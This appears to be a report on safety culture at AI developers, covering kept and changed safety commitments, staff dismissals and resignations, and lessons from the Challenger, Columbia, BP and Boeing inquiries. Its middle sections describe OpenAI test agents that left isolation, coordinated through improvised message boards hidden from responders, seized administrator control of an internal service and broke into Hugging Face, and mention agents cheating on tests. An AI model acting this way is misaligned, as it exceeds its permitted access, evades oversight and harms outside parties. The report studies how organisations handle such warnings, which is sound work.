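About a week after the reported disbandment, OpenAI had to decide whether to apply its framework to its most valuable unreleased model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond "High", the level below.

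The promise at this level covers development as well as release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

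The framework caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The framework's part of the delay had lasted between three and four weeks by then, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

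This is the best evidence among these cases that a promise can survive a reorganisation. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. It also turned the promise into a routine that doesn't depend on a particular person to uphold it. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer who gets the page knows what the commitment requires of her even if she hasn't read the framework.

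The case has weaknesses, though. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Half a year earlier it had released GPT-5.3-Codex while arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it isn't clear that the company knew its own rules better in August. But its agents had just broken into another firm, and its executives had spent a month dealing with that, so they already had cybersecurity in mind. David Robinson, a lead author of the current framework, was also apparently still on the staff, since news of his resignation came only in October. Astra is therefore evidence against the idea that a company abandons a promise as soon as it reorganizes the team behind it, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI will follow the framework once its authors have left and the break-in is two years old.

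### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. On 12 September Altman had promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.

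A week after the dismissals became public, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to the press. They wrote that Balesni, who had been coordinating with other companies on ways to keep models monitorable, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes of doing so. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

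OpenAI replied that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. These included keeping the promise about outside evaluators, which OpenAI said it would do.

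Much of this dispute is about whether the three researchers knew what the rules required. The company calls its policies clear, while the three wrote that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be right, because someone can understand a general rule against sharing confidential information and still not know how it applies to an unprecedented investigation in which his job is to share information with outsiders. The text of the rules, their dates and the messages between the researchers and their managers would settle most of this, but neither side published them with its statement. Achiam, by then a former employee, thought that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they chose, but also that OpenAI had said too little about what kind of information was involved.

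The letter's main claim about OpenAI's remaining staff is that everyone "is left guessing where the line is". The three argued that nobody can know what is safe to do if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Their evidence that colleagues are afraid is second-hand, and dismissed employees have an obvious reason to believe it. But even if OpenAI had excellent reasons that it can't disclose, an engineer who hears only that three safety researchers talked to outsiders and lost their jobs may keep her doubts to herself. The worry at least isn't new, since Kokotajlo had complained two years earlier of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks.

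### The resignation of a framework author

Robinson published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals. There is no reported connection between the two. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

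According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson complained that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He did not say that OpenAI had forgotten or broken its framework. The company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. A week later, he told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

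OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which neither confirms nor contradicts Robinson. Some readers said that anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience should disclose how much company stock they own and have sold. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew. Neither point helps much in judging Robinson's argument. The argument carries weight because Robinson wrote the rules, presumably wanted them to work, and thinks the trouble lies in how people work around them. In this report's terms, he is describing a failure of safety culture at a company where awareness may be quite good. If he is right, teaching every engineer the framework would not address his main complaint.

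### Anthropic changes its promise in public

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise, and the company published its reasons the same day. Karnofsky, one of the policy's original designers, led the rewrite, so the company had not sidelined the people responsible for the policy.

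Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic therefore split the policy into measures it will take whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

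The old promise had also been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers took the pause to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. An employee who knew the main promise but not the footnote would have misunderstood what the company had committed to, as would most of the public.

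Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy at first but later accepted it. They preferred openly changing the promise to either way of keeping it. Anthropic could have paused, which it believed would make it fall behind and lose influence over safety, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the added risk. Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" and that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments.

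Anthropic says that treating safeguards as conditions for a launch under its old policy made their importance clear to a "large and growing organization" and sped up the work on them. Its example is the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it built to comply with the policy. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but it is plausible, because a team that can't launch without a filter will learn that the filter is required. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will push staff in the same way, but the roadmap's goals are non-binding, so a team can miss one and still launch.

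When a company openly changes a promise, outsiders can follow the change by comparing the documents, but staff have to keep up with it while doing their jobs. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't give a specific reason for leaving, so it's unclear whether the dropped pause played a part.

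### Forgotten, overruled or changed

| Promise | Keepers | What became of it | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's principles for responsible AI | Ethics and Society team, with a separate policy office | Rules and policy office stayed, the team went | Unclear |
| A fifth of OpenAI's compute for Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | Leaders reportedly refused requests, then dissolved the team | Overruled |
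| Anthropic's pause | Its designers and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Removed in version 3.0, with reasons | Formally changed |
| OpenAI's rules for Critical models | Preparedness staff and the framework's authors | OpenAI slowed Astra for some weeks | Kept |
| Outside evaluators' access at OpenAI | Staff who worked with METR, among others | OpenAI says that it stands | Too early to tell |

The other closures involved no promise specific enough to classify. Nothing in the table is a clear case of forgetting, which fits poorly with the theories of turnover and lost experience. In the compute case, which looks most like a broken promise, the keepers asked for what the company had promised and the leaders refused. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, expected more cases like this. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her warning that the company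 was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

The categories also overlap. Anthropic changed its promise formally, but partly for competitive reasons that might have led another company to break it quietly. The pledge of compute may have moved from one category to another. Leaders overruled it in 2023 and 2024, and by now many OpenAI employees have probably never heard of it. Someone who asked them about it today might conclude that the company had forgotten its promise, when the staff who remembered it had left because they lost the argument.

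Forgotten promises may also be missing from these cases because of how such stories reach the public. An employee who is angry that a promise was overruled can describe what happened, but if everyone has forgotten a promise, nobody knows there is anything to report.

### Who speaks, and who doesn't

Reporters hear about safety teams mainly from people who have left them. Readers can't use the resulting stories to estimate how often companies break promises unless they know how often kept and broken promises each get reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies faced 100 occasions on which a promise was inconvenient, kept it on 90 and broke it on 10. If half of the broken promises became public, but only one in twenty of the kept ones, newspapers would carry five stories about broken promises and four or five about kept ones. A reader would think that companies break their promises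 about half the time, when the true figure in this example is 10%. The real numbers could be much worse for the companies.

Success is particularly hard to see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that outsiders don't know how often a company changed a launch because somebody inside raised a concern. Astra became public because OpenAI chose to announce it. If a product manager delays a launch by five days so that reviewers can look at a retrained model, the promise has worked as intended without producing anything to report.

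People who leave are not always free to talk, though, so their silence can also hide failures. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign. Most people would find that difficult, so the lack of complaints from earlier leavers is weak evidence that they had none.

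Motives are also hard to judge. Leike and Schulman went to a competitor, and some of the people who resigned in 2026 were already rich. The companies that answered them had customers and investors to reassure, and OpenAI possibly had a stock market listing to prepare for. It helps to separate what a person saw from what they concluded. For example, Leike could know whether his team got the compute it asked for, but he could only infer why the leaders refused.

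Employees who stay sometimes speak up too. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer about the pace of AI development. But signing a petition only shows what employees want, and they can sign without knowing who approves a launch. A fairer sample would start from commitments instead of departures. Someone could list every dated commitment that the large developers made in 2023 and 2024, choose 50 at random, and ask each company for its records of what it did about them. Some answers would be unremarkable, but in a few cases the employees asked might not know what the commitment was.

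## Accident inquiries: warnings that did not travel between levels

Accident investigators can use dated messages, meeting minutes and interviews to trace a piece of information through an organisation and see how far it got. It may never have reached anyone with the authority to act, or it may have reached someone who had that authority but carried on anyway. Training and clearer reporting rules might help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

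### Six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Both disclose that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May. Agents meant to work in isolation were leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, and some had reached the internet without permission.

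| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI hasn't said |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline and closed the known holes |
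| 19–20 July | Security staff | OpenAI's agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Began stopping tests and told Hugging Face |

According to the technical report, the people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day and got into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July. By then, according to a Reuters timeline summarised by The Decoder, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI.

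On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the outside company that makes the affected software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. That report went out within about a day, but news of the message board didn't reach the leaders of OpenAI's own response. OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour of agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is believable, because a security engineer knows what to do about a stolen administrator password, but in June 2026 she may not have known who should handle two agents asking each other for help.

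Two groups of OpenAI staff spotted the activity, although Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately describes a company that both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI estimates that its current automated monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped, since nobody noticed the second message board in time. But people had noticed the first one two weeks before the break-in, and an alert is only useful if the person who gets it knows what to do next.

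Much like the engineer with the retrained model, the on-call staff had the facts, but it isn't clear that any rule specified which behaviour they had to report upwards or who could stop a test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on both.

Others may have known too. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May, according to a footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR spoke to them in late July and August, so they may have learned this from the investigation itself. If they already knew in June, the knowledge was fairly common among researchers but didn't reach the people running the response.

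### Two employees write to executives

Another warning did reach senior executives. Two employees e-mailed them months before the break-in, worried that the newest models weren't being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard reprinted its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

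OpenAI's later account supports part of their complaint. The company was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. It is less clear whether the two employees had these tests in mind or asked for anything that would have prevented the break-in.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every security report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. Having channels doesn't resolve this complaint, because the two employees had no trouble reaching executives. Employees also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security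 decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, a warning could have reached the people who ran security without the chief executive giving it much thought.

### What the investigators could ask

METR's investigation provides independent evidence about the agents but very little about the company. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The agreed questions covered the models and the test, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

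The public has only the word of OpenAI and a few anonymous employees on why the warnings stalled. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, that they "could have". The report gives the agents' actions to the minute but covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence, without the on-call staff's reasons. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision making and safety culture, which seems fair. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its processes had shaped the response.

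### What OpenAI changed

Besides the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate and the response for each level of severity. It will specify which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system, tell outsiders or restart. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company, and it wants a test to shut down automatically if nobody answers the page.

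Most of this was still a plan in August. It addresses the right problem, because on 27 June a written trigger might have required on-call staff to call someone more senior instead of leaving the decision to them. It would have helped less with the two employees' e-mails to the executives, though an executive who wants to ignore a written trigger has to make an exception, which leaves a record. Staff also have to be willing to use the procedure, and OpenAI's later dismissal of two researchers who had worked on the investigation may have made some employees more cautious.

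### Columbia

Inquiries in other industries have studied how organisations handle warnings in much more depth. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, and about 400 NASA engineers helped them. In nearly seven months, they examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

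The day after the space shuttle Columbia launched in 2003, NASA engineers saw film of foam hitting its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but no pictures were taken. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted images. She asked other managers, but not the engineers who wanted the pictures, whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. Nobody she asked did, so she ended the effort.

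Rodney Rocha, one of those engineers, wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the investigators he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Rocha knew about the danger and whom to tell, but his own manager had already turned him down when he raised it, so he needed a second route that didn't feel like insubordination.

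The engineers' analysis did reach higher levels, but its warnings got weaker on the way. One slide had a reassuring title about what earlier tests had shown. Text near the bottom gave the size of the foam that had hit the wing as about 1,920 cubic inches, roughly 640 times the size of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests. Another manager then summarised the analysis aloud for Ham's team and left out most of the caveats.

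The board also found that NASA had reversed its usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures that managers had declined to request. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings and said little. A reviewer at an AI company would face the same problem as the engineers if she had to prove that a late retraining had made the model dangerous before anyone would pay for new tests.

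### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had lost a shuttle in a similar way 17 years before. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued on a conference call against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters, called O-rings, would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They advised against any launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers took a break to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

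The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who gave final approval had never heard of the engineers' objection. The managers on the call had overridden it and hadn't passed it on. The top officials' lack of knowledge was probably easier to fix than the managers' decision to override the objection, because NASA could simply have required managers to report any contractor's objection, including a withdrawn one.

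After studying the records for years, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the seals at all. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and officially accepted the risk. Similar damage on later flights fell within what they had already accepted. When they found worse damage, they did another analysis and widened the limit. By 1986 they considered a somewhat burned seal normal, although everyone had followed the procedures. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule.

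Her account is less flattering to the engineers than the usual one. Thiokol's engineers had helped accept the earlier damage, so on the night of the call the NASA managers could reasonably ask what had changed. The engineers were right about the cold but had poor charts to support them. Their knowledge was a strong suspicion about a problem they had helped classify as acceptable, though it is accurate enough to say that they knew and the organisation launched anyway.

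Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which hierarchy and specialisation can hide information even when nobody is trying to conceal it. People at each level shorten the information they pass upward and leave out problems that seem settled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, treats Challenger as the standard example of an organisation in which several teams know about a risk and nobody puts the knowledge together.

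Falling foam had become normal in the same way before the Columbia accident. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow it, but the accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with pictures.

OpenAI's message boards could be a faster example of what Vaughan describes, with a month between the first sighting and the advice not to stop the test. If staff had become used to agents cheating on tests, another case may not have seemed worth a call to a senior manager. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI formally accepted the boards as a tolerable risk, which is the most important step in Vaughan's account.

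### BP's refineries

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the accident and urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine the safety culture at all five of its American refineries. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the 11-member panel. It visited the refineries, interviewed people from hourly workers to corporate managers, sent in technical experts and surveyed the workforce at every site, then reported in January 2007.

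The panel found that BP's executives followed injury rates, which mostly reflect falls, burns and other accidents to individuals. Those rates were improving, and BP mistook this for a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The directors relied on what management told them. The panel concluded that "a substantial gulf" had existed between how well BP's systems for preventing such disasters worked and how well the company thought they worked.

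The staff survey showed a related gap lower down, with refinery managers generally giving more favourable answers about safety than operators and maintenance workers did. The panel thought well of the culture at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but found that BP had not established trust and open communication between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. A single company average would have hidden the differences between levels and between sites. An AI company that surveys its staff about safety should therefore report the answers by level and by team, although this may make it hard to keep answers anonymous in small teams.

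BP's directors had the wrong kind of information about safety. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if it took a drop in how often a chatbot gives offensive answers as evidence that the company was keeping its promises about biological weapons.

### Boeing

Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Kroll and colleagues cite them as an example of what business pressure can do. They say Boeing suppressed many safety activities on a new subsystem, telling regulators that a version on a military tanker had performed well, although the new one had important differences that pilots weren't told about. After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture, a broader task than explaining the crashes. The panel's 24 members reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, held more than 250 interviews and met employees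 at six sites. They published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024.

The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. By this time Boeing had formal safety policies, training and several ways to report a concern. But the panel found that the procedures kept changing, which confused employees, and that people at all levels were unfamiliar with the company's safety measures. Some did not know which reporting system to use or when. Others doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. They included employees who approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and their managers could still influence their pay.

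The Boeing panel came closer than the other inquiries to measuring awareness as defined here. Many of Boeing's employees knew that the company had made safety commitments but were unsure what these required of them or where to raise doubts. Part of the confusion came from documents that Boeing kept revising, so more documents might not have helped. Anthropic also revises its policy often, and its staff could easily become confused in the same way unless somebody tells each team which changes affect its work.

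### A test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, on some Bing users in India, apparently without the required approval of the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after looking again it confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

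The basic facts are well supported, but nobody has held a formal inquiry, and it isn't known whether the people running the test didn't know the rule or chose to ignore it. Microsoft's mistaken denial suggests that knowledge of what had happened was still patchy a year and a half later. OpenAI's directors may also have been poorly informed at the time. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of them learned of the breach when an employee stopped them in a corridor after a board meeting of about six hours, in which Altman had not mentioned it.

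The test also gave real users access to a model through a partner company, a route the developer's own release checks may not cover.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. Everyone who reads about 27 June now knows what happened on 11 July, but the on-call staff had only one alert about one test, probably among many other alerts. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff's advice was careless or ordinary without knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that spring and how many came to nothing. Someone could disguise the alert, mix it with a dozen harmless ones and ask experienced responders at other companies which tests they would stop.

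Some evidence avoids part of this problem because people recorded it before the accident. About two months before the Texas City explosion, the consulting firm Telos surveyed and interviewed refinery staff for the site's manager. The consultants wrote that they had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. The Boeing panel also did most of its work before January 2024, when a section of fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. But companies receive many warnings, and we mostly hear about the ones that came true.

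A bigger difficulty is that inquiries into companies nearly always lack uneventful cases for comparison. The Challenger engineers had a similar problem. On the night of the call, they and the managers looked only at flights with seal damage and saw no clear connection with temperature, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, which made the pattern visible. All four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

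The BP panel came closest to comparing sites that had a disaster with sites that did not, because it studied five refineries and only one had just exploded. It found instances of poor discipline and tolerance of serious deviations at all five, and said it did not think such problems were limited to BP. Since the other four refineries had these problems too, stalled warnings may matter less than inquiries suggest, but five sites are too few to tell. Suppose that bad communication triples a refinery's yearly risk of a disaster, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters would be 0.15 for five refineries with bad communication and 0.05 for five with good communication, so both groups would most likely have none. The Columbia board compared NASA with other organisations, including the US Navy's submarine safety programme, but it chose that programme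 because of its good record.

The agreement between these inquiries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Vaughan helped the Columbia board write its chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work on system safety Kroll and colleagues rely on heavily, sat on the BP panel. The inquiries may have found the same failures because those failures are common, but these people also started with similar ideas about what to look for.

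The inquiries are still useful to an AI company because they show in detail how a warning can stall, which suggests what to check. Kroll and colleagues want senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses and rewards for "curmudgeons", habitually critical people who have much in common with keepers. But they think such measures can only improve safety, never "solve" it, and they criticise developers who adopt risk-reduction rituals without checking that these make anything safer.

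On this view, a safety culture takes continual work to maintain. OpenAI can write its escalation triggers once, but it will have to keep checking that new on-call staff know and use them, including in years when nothing goes wrong.

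## What company policies and laws require staff to know

Company frameworks, a European code, a California law and two voluntary standards each cover part of what staff must know, or be told, about safety commitments. They show what outsiders can hold a company to.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, produced the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely mentions it, 50% for a moderate amount of detail and 75% for a lot.

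One researcher marked the governance criteria and another marked the rest. Two more then checked all 780 marks for consistency, and the team reviewed them until few disagreements remained. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each mark, so readers can check whether a company was marked too harshly. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

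Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has tried to meet in full. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would still get only 54%. It would get 75% on governance alone, where the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance sections mostly by adopting existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and auditors.

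The overall mark is a poor guide to whether a company's staff know its commitments. The closest criterion is risk culture, where a framework can earn credit for training, safety drills or a general promise to build such a culture. Risk culture makes up a third of the culture marks, which make up a tenth of the governance marks, and governance is a quarter of the total. A company that went from zero to full marks on risk culture would therefore raise its overall mark by about 0.8 percentage points (1/3 × 1/10 × 1/4).

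Eight of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, got 10% or less on risk culture. Ten got at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. A typical framework therefore describes that decision fairly well but has little on how engineers are supposed to learn which facts to supply for it. METR's list of nine elements common to these policies similarly includes accountability, meaning internal and external oversight, but nothing specifically about teaching staff the policy.

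NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, at 75%. Its framework describes making attention to risk part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also provides for regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. Drills seem particularly useful, because an engineer who has practised stopping a release will remember whom to call.

There are reasons to be cautious about NVIDIA's mark. METR points out that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophes, so the daily habits it describes may have more to do with ordinary product hazards than with biological weapons. Companies outside the leading five had the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that the others may find ambitious promises easier to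 publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Anthropic and xAI each scored 50% on risk culture, for measures that have little to do with whether staff know the company's safety commitments. Anthropic had promised regular compulsory training in information security, and xAI had said it might survey employees about where AI was heading. An engineer could complete either without learning that a retrained model needs a new review.

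The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25%, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or challenge other people's. None of the 65 criteria covers deputies or succession, so a company could get full marks for its risk officer without having anyone ready to take over when the officer leaves.

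Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero for internal audit. Internal auditors are among the few employees whose job is to compare a company's policies with its work, so they could find out whether product managers know the retraining rule. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its general internal audit covers its framework. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine how well the company controls AI risks or only whether it followed its procedures.

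### Five companies compared

The table describes five of the frameworks as they stood when Stelling and colleagues scored them, plus one later change at Anthropic. The percentages in the second column are the scores for risk culture, and those in the last column are the scores for encouraging staff to speak up.

| Company | Training and daily practice | Named roles | Ways for staff to report or ask |
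|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular information-security training (50%) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous reports to the officer, with a route to directors if the report concerns the officer (90%); informal questions since 2026 |
| OpenAI | Barely mentioned (10%) | Safety Advisory Group; a safety committee of the board | A whistleblowing policy (25%); summaries of test results on request |
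| Google DeepMind | Limited detail (25%) | None; an "appropriate governance function" | Not mentioned (0%) |
| Microsoft | Barely mentioned (10%) | Chief Responsible AI Officer; senior executives who own risks | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation (75%) |
| NVIDIA | Interviews, drills and risk-aware daily work (75%) | Risk teams with authority to intervene; no risk officer | Barely mentioned (10%) |

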